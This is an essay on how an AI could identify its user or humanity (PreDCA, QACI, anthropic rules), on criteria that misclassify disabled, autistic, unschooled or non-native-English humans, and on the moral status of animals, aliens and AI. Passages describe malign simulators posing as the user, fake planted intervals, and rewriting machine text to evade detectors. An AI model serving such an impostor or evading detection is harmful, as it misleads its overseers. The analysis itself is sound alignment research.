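The sum covers every pair of possible action a and observation o, and p stands for probability. If the observation is independent of the action, p(a, o) equals p(a) p(o), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

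Suppose the AI displays one of 16 symbols at random. The engineer reads it and learns log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. Her cat notices only whether the screen flashes, which happens for 8 of the symbols, so the cat learns 1 bit. The colleague next door learns nothing until the engineer talks to him at lunch.

In the other direction, the engineer presses one of 16 keys at random and the AI receives all 4 bits. The cat wanders to one of 16 places in the room, and the AI's camera shows only whether she is in one of the two places in front of it. That gives the AI about 0.54 bits.

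| Agent | From the AI to the agent | From the agent to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Cat | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Colleague, before lunch | 0 bits | 0 bits |

### From causal cones to a user

Kosoy combines these links into two cones, like the regions of space and time that a flash of light can reach or come from.

1. The future cone contains every moment in any agent's life that the AI can affect once it starts running.
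2. The past cone contains every moment in any agent's life that can affect the AI by some later time t.
3. An agent meets the intersection of the cones if the AI can affect it and it can then affect the AI by time t.
4. The AI finds the precursor that meets the intersection for the smallest t and treats it as the user.

The engineer might read a symbol and type a reply in five seconds. The colleague can't respond until after lunch, and an alien four light years away would need at least eight years.

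The cat may be faster than any of them, though. If a flash startles her into the camera's view within half a second, she meets the intersection first and the AI takes her for its user. A refinement of Kosoy's would probably prevent this. Designers fix t at a value for which they expect only the user to qualify, and the AI chooses the agent that still qualifies at the highest threshold of mutual information. In the example, the cat qualifies only up to 0.54 bits, while the engineer qualifies up to 4. Kosoy introduced the refinement for a different reason, which is that the rule can't require a perfect link in both directions. The user can see every symbol the AI displays, but the AI's sensors may miss many of the nerve signals leaving her brain.

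The strongest link might not belong to a human. Suppose a program checks the AI's output for errors before the engineer sees it. The program reads all 4 bits and replies within a millisecond, so if it counts as an agent and a precursor, its link could be faster than hers and carry more information. Designers would have to keep such programs, as well as the cat, out of the loop.

Designers may also disagree about which programs are agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine two ways of attributing goals, from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Kosoy's ADAM scores each policy, but designers still have to choose how high a score makes something an agent. That choice could matter a great deal for the error checker, though it hardly matters for a thermostat.

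### The 2023 version and later work

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the same idea more simply. The AI is switched on in a room with its user, who can see everything it outputs, and it can observe much of what she does. Early in its history, the AI therefore has a short, tight causal loop with her that it has with no other agent. The AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. Checking only nearby agents also makes false alarms much less likely.

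The AI also works out when it first began to influence the user and infers her goals only from who she was before then, so it gains nothing by changing her. Her past self is enough to determine her whole policy, because an agent in this framework is a program, which specifies what she would do even in situations she has never faced. If several equivalent programs describe her, the AI would probably choose between them by description length.

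Different hypotheses can contain different users, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests Nash bargaining, which chooses the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback. The parties are all the possible users, each with their own beliefs and goals, and the fallback is the policy with the highest expected utility. An attacker that the AI mistook for a user would presumably be included in the bargaining too.

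Later work has mostly concerned the mathematics behind this rule. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes what it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier framework. Because of that limitation, an AI might have identified the engineer perfectly and still ignored her wish that certain computations never run, such as simulations of people in pain. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy calls the protocol "one candidate approach", and user identification is not among the group's main topics. She has written that she hopes to build a superintelligence on the protocol eventually, but only after much more theory and extensive tests on small models.

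### An attacker in the user's place

Kosoy doubted that the causal method would remove the need to detect malign agents, because a malign simulation hypothesis might be set up so that the attacker is the user. The mutual information test could make this fairly easy. A simulator can read every symbol the AI displays and change every pixel its camera receives, whereas the engineer affects only the keyboard and part of the picture, so the simulator has the stronger link. It can also pause the simulation while it thinks, so that its reply seems to arrive instantly.

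The result depends on how designers use the strength of links to identify users. If every agent whose link exceeds a fixed threshold counts as a user, the AI finds both the simulator and the engineer, and discards the hypothesis because it has two users. If the AI always chooses the agent with the strongest link, it serves the simulator.

A fixed threshold looks safer, but it has to be high enough to exclude the cat, or the AI would find two users in the true hypothesis and discard that hypothesis too. The simulator could also replace the engineer with a puppet too crude to count as an agent, leaving the simulator as the only candidate. A rough limit on the user's capability might still exclude the simulator.

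### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy hopes to show that the AI will never settle on a hypothesis in which somebody else has taken the engineer's place. She models her approach on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same probabilities, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, their estimates must be equal. Her counterpart, the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, is that agents who describe the same universe from a bird's-eye view should reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence.

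Suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob. If each describes the world from their own position, Alice has more reason than Bob to suspect that somebody is simulating her. Even if both came to believe in simulators, each would imagine being the one the simulators wanted to steer.

From a bird's-eye view, they have less reason to disagree. A convincing simulation of Alice's experience has to include Bob, and Bob should expect to be wherever in the universe the computation that constitutes him runs, even if that is in a simulation built to fool Alice.

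If we replace Alice with the AI and Bob with the engineer, any hypothesis the AI settles on should correctly place the engineer at the terminal. The engineer would also accept that hypothesis if she could reason as well as the AI. An attacker would have no way to become the user.

The conjecture has several assumptions that nobody has established:

- **Shared evidence.** The engineer and the AI must each see most of what the other sees. This is plausible for an AI that has just woken up in her workshop, but less so for one that has read most of the internet.
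- **A bird's-eye view.** The engineer must reason from this view as well as the AI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether people do.
- **Similar starting beliefs.** Kosoy expects the difference to be like measuring simplicity in two programming languages. Enough evidence would normally make such a difference unimportant, but the AI might do something irreversible before it had that evidence.
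- **Similar goals.** Kosoy isn't sure the result needs this assumption. If it does, the argument is circular, because the AI has the engineer's goals only if it has already identified her correctly. She concedes that this might make the result a useless tautology, though there may be a way to resolve the circle.

The framework has no general rule for updating beliefs on evidence, so "similar beliefs" in the conjecture refers to beliefs only as they show in behaviour.

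*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that the AI could also accept low-fidelity simulations of the user as agents. It would then find a crude copy of the engineer at the terminal, and the simulator that wrote the copy could have given it goals the engineer doesn't share. Soto similarly worried that a malign hypothesis might contain the right person but model her slightly wrongly, in just the way that changes what the AI does.

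### From one user to humanity

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user and leaves the reader to work out the extension to groups. Allowing weaker or slower causal links won't pick out humanity. After the engineer, the next agents to qualify are the cat and the colleague, and a loop long enough to include everyone on Earth would also include many animals. The AI would again need a criterion for recognising humans to separate the people from the animals.

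Designers could perhaps give each of a thousand people a terminal and discard any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly a thousand users. That might work for a large committee, but it's hard to imagine doing this for eight billion people.

Kosoy speculates that one user may be enough, because the AI itself could arrange superrational cooperation among all the agents who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. In superrational cooperation, each agent cooperates because it expects others who reason the same way to cooperate too. People with no influence over whether such an AI exists would still depend on the goodwill of those who have some. A user's utility function includes any wish that everyone else be treated well, but some users may not have that wish.

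If there are several users, the AI also has to combine their goals. In one proposal, the users bargain, with everyone's death as the initial fallback if they don't agree. Before the bargaining, the AI adjusts each user's utility function by assuming that the other users' experiences are whatever that user would most like them to be. A user who wants a rival to suffer then gains no bargaining power from that wish. The adjustment also removes kind wishes about other users, but this matters less because those users can bargain for themselves.

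### Locating a file instead of a mind

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, doesn't require finding a mind. Tamsin Leake, who works on QACI at the alignment group Orthogonal, took from PreDCA the idea of an AI that looks for itself in a model of the whole world. QACI doesn't infer a utility function from the user's brain, because it is hard to know whether Kosoy's mathematics would capture the part of the mind whose goals we want.

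The AI sends a large random file, the "question", to the engineer's computer. She thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the "answer". The AI then runs the rest of its code, with a goal that depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different. For example, it could work out how she would have answered "What utility function represents human values?" It could then imagine asking her to improve that answer, and repeat this until one of the imagined engineers says the work is finished.

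To find the interval within a hypothesis, the AI looks for the question, the answer and its own code, in that causal order. It doesn't check whether a human wrote the answer; the designers ensure that one did by choosing who sits at the computer. A long random file is a very good label because the same million random bits almost certainly won't occur twice by chance.

The main weakness is that the AI may find the wrong data. A file in a computer is a pattern of electric charges, and a hypothesis about particles doesn't specify which pattern is the file. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses functions called carvers, which pick out the file in one world and try to extract the corresponding data from others. They are expected to return garbage in the immense majority of worlds, and the hope is that the successes will outweigh the noise.

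*QACI*, an essay on how to locate the files, also considers that the AI itself or distant aliens could deliberately fill their surroundings with fake intervals that are easier to locate than the real one. A simplicity prior would then give the fakes more weight. The essay proposes considering only intervals that come before the first instance of the AI. This excludes fakes the AI makes, but not earlier fakes made by others. It also gives little protection in a malign simulation, where the simulators control everything that happens before the AI starts.

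In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson believe their mathematics fills in most of the critical details. Leake also acknowledges that the mathematics might describe strange worlds unlike ours. One idea is to count a world as ours only if it contains a copy of Wikipedia, but a simulator could supply a copy too.

### Serving whoever could pose the problem

Another proposal, posted on the forum LessWrong, draws on the anthropic principle rather than on causal position or specifically human features. Under that principle, we find ourselves in a universe that allows intelligent life because nobody could observe any other kind. Similarly, only beings with enough computing power to design self-improving AI can face the alignment problem, and the problem changes completely once such an AI has improved itself far enough. Evolved beings working on alignment should therefore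 fall within a narrow range of computing power, which evolution might take about 1,000 years to cross.

A society does this work together, but the AI has to serve individuals. The rule therefore selects the largest unit whose parts work well together towards the same ends and whose computing power exceeds some minimum. The minimum excludes single cells, and choosing the largest unit stops the AI from counting the two halves of the engineer's brain as separate people. Companies should fail this test because their employees pursue too many aims of their own. Aliens much like us would qualify, which the proposal lists as an advantage.

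Nobody has yet turned "well together" into a precise measure, and the computing requirement seems to favour the wrong agents. The proposal estimates that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10<sup>18</sup>, so a machine with a single owner could qualify more easily than the engineer. Its author accepts that the rule might admit supercomputers and exclude young children. This requirement would cause a worse problem for PreDCA, because a minimum without a maximum also admits any superintelligence that simulates our world.

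## Humans whom a criterion could miss

An AI that serves humanity, and not just its user, still needs a criterion for recognising humans, and the people it wrongly rejects are unlikely to be a random sample. Each kind of test tends to miss particular groups, such as people who can't move or who never went to school, and the AI then leaves their particular needs out when it weighs the needs of humanity.

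### People who cannot act

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state, meaning she was sometimes awake but showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request increased blood flow in particular regions of her brain, much as it did in healthy volunteers, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

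In cognitive motor dissociation, a patient follows instructions mentally but gives no visible response. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues looked for it in 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres (*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, 2024). Staff first gave each patient a standard bedside examination. They also gave commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which picks up electrical signals at the scalp. About a third of the patients had both kinds of recording.

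Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed them according to at least one recording. The true share could be higher, because the recordings detected a response in only 43 (38 per cent) of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside. The mental tasks require minutes of sustained attention, and the researchers had set their analysis to avoid false positives. A positive result is therefore fairly good evidence that a patient understood the commands, but a negative result is only weak evidence that they did not.

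The figure of a quarter may not apply to such patients in general. The sample wasn't random, and the share ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different tasks and methods. MRI and EEG results also hardly matched on which patients had responded. *Can she hear me?*, a later paper about what these patients may experience, likewise puts the share at up to one in four. It notes that movement has traditionally been the only reliable sign of the abilities in question.

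PreDCA could repeat the doctors' mistake, depending on where the AI draws the agent's boundary. If the boundary is at the muscles, a completely paralysed patient's policy is to do nothing, whatever happens. A very short program produces that policy, so her g is close to zero for every goal. The AI might then not count her as an agent, and so never apply the human criterion to her. If the boundary is at the surface of the cortex, signals that never reach a muscle count as actions, so she can act by imagining tennis to answer a question.

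The patient's behaviour before her brain injury could also identify her, but only if the AI treats her as the same agent before and after it. This wouldn't help someone whose brain was injured before birth.

### People who lack the ability

Children start to answer the question about Sally's marble correctly at about age four. Around 130 million children are born each year, so a criterion that required a correct answer would exclude about half a billion young children. It would also exclude many people with advanced dementia or severe intellectual disability.

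One repair would be to accept anyone who meets the criterion at some point in life, though this would still miss some people with severe intellectual disability, who never meet it. It could include a man with dementia, who may have met the criterion for seventy years. It could also include an infant, because her policy includes what she would do after six years of experience, provided that the AI counts her brain's growth as part of the program rather than as a replacement for it.

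Autistic people are a more disputed case. Since the 1980s, many psychologists have held that autistic people lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. Yet some autistic children passed even the early false-belief tests. LaCroix (2023) argues in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* that the psychologists' claim is false, that the supposed deficit explains autistic behaviour poorly, and that experiments have failed to measure it.

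A 2026 commentary on LaCroix, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, replies that he ignores a great many meta-analyses (pooled results from separate studies) covering more than 40 years of research. But the commentary's conclusion is about averages, and saying that autistic people have a lower average is much weaker than saying that they lack theory of mind.

Pooling studies also can't correct a fault they share. In the widely used Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes each person's thoughts or feelings. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind* argues that researchers should abandon it. If the test measures something other than the ability to recognise mental states, such as vocabulary, pooling studies that use it will only estimate that other thing more precisely.

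A difference in average scores would be enough to make a criterion for recognising humans unfair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a good test follow a bell curve and that autistic people average one standard deviation lower than others. A pass mark that rejects 2.3 per cent of other people would then reject 16 per cent of autistic people. Most autistic people would pass, but they would be seven times as likely as others to be rejected.

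A writer in The Transmitter heard a speaker on animal minds define theory of mind as the capacity that autistic people lack. Under that careless definition, a criterion that treated theory of mind as a mark of humanity would exclude autistic people from those whose wishes count. The belief already does harm without any AI. Teachers and health workers who assume that autistic people lack empathy are less likely to trust their accounts or involve them in decisions, according to Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026).

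Durham University also describes an alternative view, in which communication breaks down because two people think and communicate differently. If so, some failures on these tests may depend on who designed them as well as who took them.

### Norms from narrow samples

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists base too many claims about humans on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Their leading example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins that spread outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it.

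In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the illusion to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. American students saw a strong effect, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed to see none. Segall proposed that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to interpret the fins as corners. Henrich and colleagues therefore saw the illusion as partly a product of culture. They asked which psychological processes anyone could assume were universal if even basic vision varied this much.

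Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly doesn't create the Müller-Lyer illusion. They describe an experiment in which nine Indian children born with cataracts all showed the illusion within hours of first seeing clearly after surgery. Blindfolded people get a similar illusion from tracing raised lines with a finger. In one experiment, one line had to be about 30 per cent longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28 per cent by sight. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines also chose the one that looks longer to us.

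The original data have problems too. Segall's team excluded participants who chose the line favoured by the illusion every time, reasoning that they couldn't have been judging length carefully. But those participants could have been the people who saw the illusion most strongly. With everyone included, Zulu participants scored closer to the Western samples. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga people in India saw a stronger illusion than the English did.

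Other illusions may be better evidence of cultural differences. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) answered Amir and Firestone with new data from the UK, the US, and a town and rural villages in Namibia, and found large differences across several illusions. One was the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of British and American participants saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, while 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional villages saw circles first or saw only circles.

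Age can matter as well as culture. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment on the Development* compared 336 people in the UK and Namibia. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of seven or eight, but traditional Himba children showed none until nine or ten, and their illusion remained weaker into adulthood. Amir and Firestone extend their criticism to claims about this illusion, so a large difference on one figure shouldn't count as proof that culture shapes vision in general.

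The Müller-Lyer illusion would make a poor signature of a human mind whether or not it depends on culture. If it does, a test for it would exclude whole populations of humans, and if it doesn't, the test would still admit guppies, which also see the illusion. The Coffer illusion would be worse, because designers who tested only people from their own society might assume that all humans see rectangles first. Their criterion would then exclude nearly every traditional Himba villager.

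Tests of reasoning can have the same fault, even when they look neutral. Standard tests of executive function, the ability to control one's own thinking and behaviour, ask people to follow arbitrary rules, such as sorting cards by colour and then re-sorting them by shape. In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) suggest that these tests may partly measure schooling.

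An older experiment tested Kpelle adults in West Africa who had never attended school. All of them understood the task and sorted the cards once, but 35 per cent didn't sort them a second way, even with unlimited time and explanations, and 84 per cent didn't find a third. In societies with universal schooling, children can usually re-sort cards by the age of five. The Kpelle participants were competent farmers who had never had a reason to practise re-sorting.

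Kroupin and colleagues gave six common tests to children in the UK, Bolivia and the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. Children from rural communities with little or no schooling performed very differently from the others. This doesn't show that they had less control over their thinking. In work that Kroupin and colleagues cite, mostly unschooled adults did better than schooled Westerners when the task was less arbitrary.

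The interpretation is still in dispute. Mazzaferro, Obradovic and colleagues (2026) criticised the argument in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, and Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) defended it in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*. The dispute matters for the classifiers that Rmus and colleagues trained to separate people from language models, because the tasks included card sorting and memory for digits. The participants came from Prolific, so presumably nearly all of them had been to school. We can't tell from high accuracy on that sample how the classifiers would classify a Kpelle farmer.

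### Human writing flagged as machine writing

Schools have already used software designed to detect machine-written text, which is a rough criterion for recognising humans. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, compared with 5 per cent of 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

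Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. If the model gives every word in an essay a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models mostly produce likely words. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use likely words, so their text can have low perplexity as well.

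Liang and colleagues checked this explanation by having ChatGPT rewrite the essays. They also tested whether rewriting could disguise college application essays that ChatGPT had written.

| Essays | Change | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Vocabulary more like a native speaker's | 61% | 12% |
| American pupils | Simpler vocabulary | 5% | 57% |
| ChatGPT's own | More literary language | up to 100% | up to 13% |

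So the TOEFL writers could look more human by letting a machine edit their work, and machine-written text could pass as human if it used fancier words. The samples were small, and most of the detectors were built around GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Liang and colleagues warned that detectors based on newer models might perform differently. Their figures are best read as a record of what went wrong in early 2023, when a feature that was useful on average turned out to depend on how well the writer knew English.

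### Accepting people by ancestry

A criterion based on ancestry would accept an infant, a paralysed patient and a Kpelle farmer without testing what they can do, because all three have human parents. It would also exclude the alien and any simulator in another universe, since neither shares an ancestor with the engineer.

In the simplest version, an agent is human if its parents were. This rule needs a starting point, because otherwise it leads back indefinitely. If the engineer is human, so are her parents and theirs. About six million years and perhaps 240,000 generations ago, the chain reaches ancestors she shares with chimpanzees. If those ancestors are human, so are chimpanzees, and tracing the chain further back would make the cat human too.

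Designers could stop this by setting a limit. For instance, the AI could accept anyone who shares an ancestor with the engineer within the past 500,000 years, which would include every living person but no chimpanzees. Early hominids would be harder to classify, because a mother and daughter on opposite sides of any limit would have been almost identical. And because Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors, the rule might accept a late Neanderthal who had one modern human ancestor but reject an earlier one with a very similar mind.

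Comparing DNA doesn't remove the problem. Two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at roughly one in eighty, so a threshold can easily separate living humans from living apes. But extinct hominids would fill much of the gap between them.

The borderline cases disappear if the AI serves only those who are alive when it starts. Any limit between about 500,000 and six million years then gives the same result. The drawback is that the AI ignores what the dead wanted, which may be acceptable but isn't what the original PreDCA does.

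A criterion based on ancestry also faces Soto's objection to physical criteria, because the AI would have to recognise parents or DNA in a hypothesis about quantum fields. An emulation of the engineer would fail the criterion unless copying a brain counted as reproduction. Future humans who ran a malign simulation would pass, even if their abilities or aims had changed greatly.

### Accepting people by kind

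The AI could accept any agent that belongs to a kind whose typical members pass its tests, just as a cat that loses a leg is still a cat even though we describe cats as four-legged. An infant or an unresponsive patient would qualify because typical humans can plan and talk. An emulation could also qualify if designers defined the kind by how minds are organised.

If the AI judges an agent by the typical member of its kind, the result depends on which kind it chooses, since every agent belongs to many. The infant is a human, a primate and an occupant of the workshop. A typical primate fails most of the tests. If three engineers share the workshop with one cat, the typical occupant passes, so the cat is accepted too. Choosing "human" gives the desired answer, but the AI can't start from that category because it is trying to work out which agents belong to it.

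The AI might be able to find natural kinds using description length. Two agents have a lot in common if describing them together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. An infant's brain and the engineer's grow from almost identical rules, so once the AI has described one, describing the other should take relatively few extra bits, fewer than describing the cat's would. The AI could group agents by these savings and then test the typical member of each group.

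Grouping also has weaknesses. If the groups are too narrow, the AI might treat a population with an unusual upbringing as a separate kind and reject everyone in it because its typical members can't re-sort cards. Early hominids form a gradual series, so whether *Homo erectus* joins our group depends on how much difference the designers allow within a group. A simulator could also fill its computer with emulated humans and try to pass as an unusual member of their kind.

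### Accepting any one of several marks

Designers could instead accept an agent that shows any one of several marks, which seems fairer than requiring all of them. A paralysed patient might then qualify by her brain activity and a Kpelle farmer by language. Only 2 of the 91 TOEFL essays would have passed if all seven detectors had needed to classify an essay as human, whereas 73 would have passed if one detector had been enough.

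The other 18 essays failed all seven detectors. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently at the same average rate, we would expect at most about three essays to do so. Adding more tests of the same kind therefore does little for the people whom those tests are worst at recognising. Someone with profound disabilities may fail tests of memory, language and planning all for the same reason.

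The more serious problem is false accepts. If 20 independent marks each appear in half of non-humans, all but about one non-human in a million will have at least one of them. The rule can therefore work only if every mark is rare in non-humans. If each of the 20 marks appears in one non-human in a million, the rule will admit at most 20 in a million. Few of the signatures psychologists have measured are nearly that rare, and an attacker has to fake only the easiest one.

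A short list of criteria that includes ancestry would miss fewer humans than a long list of abilities. Ancestry would cover every living person, and similarity to human brain architecture could cover emulations. However, an early hominid excluded by the ancestry limit might still qualify through its brain, so the designers would have to draw a second line between humans and early hominids, based on brain architecture.

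## Non-human minds: wrongly admitted or wrongly shut out

A criterion loose enough to include every human may also include agents that aren't human, giving each of them a say over what the AI does. Correctly classifying an agent as non-human can also lead to harm. The engineer's cat isn't human, but if designers take that to mean she doesn't matter, the AI may give her welfare no weight.

### One test for two jobs

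PreDCA's classifier determines whose goals the AI pursues. This is a separate question from whether an agent is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. Most societies already make this distinction for children, who have legal protection long before they can vote.

Kosoy labels animals "irrelevant", which makes the two questions easy to confuse, although the label isn't a judgement about their welfare. Suppose a second team needs a list of everyone the AI could harm, and reuses the classifier's list of humans to save time. The AI then compares two designs for a power station, one of which would kill a million birds a year. Because birds aren't on the list, the AI ignores their deaths and builds whichever design is cheaper, even though the classifier made no mistakes in identifying humans.

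Designers would do no better by widening the human criterion to cover everything that can suffer, because birds and any simulator that can suffer would then have a say in the AI's goals.

A wrongly accepted agent can gain far more than its share of the vote. Yudkowsky, who proposed the nonperson predicate, also proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI does what existing humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, wherever most of them would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers letting people bargain over the result, and in a 2023 note Yudkowsky accepts that Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one version, where a random participant becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of participants want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the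 best outcome is good. For the other 99 per cent, the random draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for being left alone.

Few humans may want such a thing, but a criterion that accepted hostile non-humans would bring in participants who do. (The Nash bargaining in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has a different fallback, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly.)

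An accepted agent could also take almost all resources without being hostile. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe digital minds that get far more well-being than a human does from the same resources, perhaps because they think thousands of times faster or feel pleasure more intensely. An AI that maximised total well-being would direct nearly all its resources to such minds. Giving every agent an equal say prevents this, but if a thermostat passed the test, it would count as much as a person.

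### The argument from species overlap

Designers who want one test for both jobs need an ability that justifies giving humans, and only humans, full moral consideration. The philosopher Peter Singer and others argue that no such ability exists, because whichever one we choose, either some animals have it or some humans lack it. For example, all humans can feel pain, but so can many animals, and although only humans can do advanced mathematics, many can't. This argument from species overlap is better known as the argument from marginal cases. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* calls that name misleading and attributes it to a defender of speciesism, the practice of favouring one's own species.

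A classifier can avoid this overlap by using ancestry. But ancestry isn't an ability, so anyone who uses it to decide who matters has to defend it on other grounds.

According to Animal Ethics, we can either give less consideration to the many humans who lack the ability chosen as the criterion, or accept that having interests is enough for a being to deserve full respect. To have interests, a being must be sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009), Singer instead proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that also applies to animals.

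### Kind, kinship and taking sides

Carl Cohen, defending the use of animals in medical research, argued in 1986 that we shouldn't test individuals one by one for the ability to make moral choices. Humans are the kind of being that can make such choices, and a human who can't still belongs to that kind. But Cohen has to explain why species is the kind that matters, just as designers who accept agents by kind have to justify the kind they choose. His view also has odd results for exceptional animals. If a mutation made one cat as thoughtful as a person, most people would judge her by her own mind, not by those of typical cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* also question why someone who falls below the norm for a species should have the moral status that goes with meeting it.

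Eva Kittay bases the status of people with severe cognitive disabilities on their relations to other humans. A daughter is somebody's child whatever her abilities. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, however, Oscar Horta argues that humans and other animals overlap in their relations as well as their abilities. Some humans have nobody who cares about them, while the engineer may love her cat. Kittay can appeal to wider connections among all humans, but she then has to explain why those connections don't extend to other species.

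She also holds that no argument should persuade us to accept painful experiments on a person who can't consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, two philosophers have adapted an argument of G. E. Moore's to this debate. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to deny it. Such certainty seems a good reason to protect every human, but it is no reason to exclude anyone else. Kittay's main opponent, Jeff McMahan, bases moral status on an individual's own psychological capacities. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that both of them ultimately rely on deeply held convictions about who belongs among moral equals.

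Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought that being human is an ordinary and respectable reason for helping someone, and that it needs no justification from a neutral point of view. He imagined well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human agreed with them, Williams thought, we could fairly ask whose side that person was on. Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams against Savulescu and Singer.

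Williams's argument supports PreDCA's choice of whom to obey better than it supports ignoring everyone else. Being on our own side is a reason to build an AI that pursues human goals, but hardly a reason to treat its effects on other beings as unimportant, and aliens could use the same argument to disregard us. An essay from the Prindle Institute points out that being human might be sufficient for moral consideration without being necessary. A human infant would then qualify by being human, and an intelligent alien could qualify on other grounds.

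### Animals and aliens

If sentience is enough for moral consideration, a cat doesn't need to pass any of the tests that separate animals from humans. She very likely feels pain, so an AI shouldn't hurt her without a good reason, but it can protect her without obeying her. Yudkowsky worries about giving mammals a say because, once the AI had extrapolated their wishes far beyond their present minds, they might choose to rule over other animals and let them suffer.

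Intelligent aliens are a harder case for a human-only rule, because they might have every ability that anyone has cited in favour of humans. Cohen would have to give them the same standing as us if their kind can make moral choices. They would lack the human ties that matter to Kittay and Williams, but that doesn't make it acceptable to wipe them out.

PreDCA might accidentally endanger a harmless alien. If the AI had classed the alien as "irrelevant" and later needed more energy, it might enclose the alien's sun. The alien's survival would then depend on how much the engineer cared about strangers she would never meet.

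### When an AI system would count

Philosophers disagree about which properties matter in AI systems and which systems have them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports a near consensus that a being is a person if it is sentient and can act for moral reasons. Whether either property alone would be enough is controversial.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three conditions that are necessary but perhaps not sufficient:

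- **Agency.** The system adapts its behaviour in many environments to achieve coherent goals.
- **Theory of mind.** It has beliefs about what others believe, and uses them to communicate.
- **Self-awareness.** It knows facts about itself, realises that they apply to it, learns about itself by introspection, and can evaluate its own goals and change them.

Ward found the evidence on language models inconclusive. Some models did better than people on some tests of theory of mind, but their scores depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although their training data never mentioned it. Ward knew of no test of whether a model could reconsider its own goals. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and models of similar age.

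Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base personhood on two "moral powers" from the political philosopher John Rawls: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. A system with both would be a person even if it felt nothing. They doubt that current AI agents have these powers or that future ones will develop them spontaneously, but they think designers may soon be able to build them in. The powers must also last. A program that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

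In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) look for sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and judge that today's language models don't qualify.

Some sceptics doubt that language models have beliefs or intentions. Ward quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who points out that people learn language by dealing with one another in a shared world, while a language model has no body. Others would say that a theory of personhood without sentience leaves out what matters most, whether the system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we would wrong an artificial person by treating it as merely something that feels, just as we would wrong a human.

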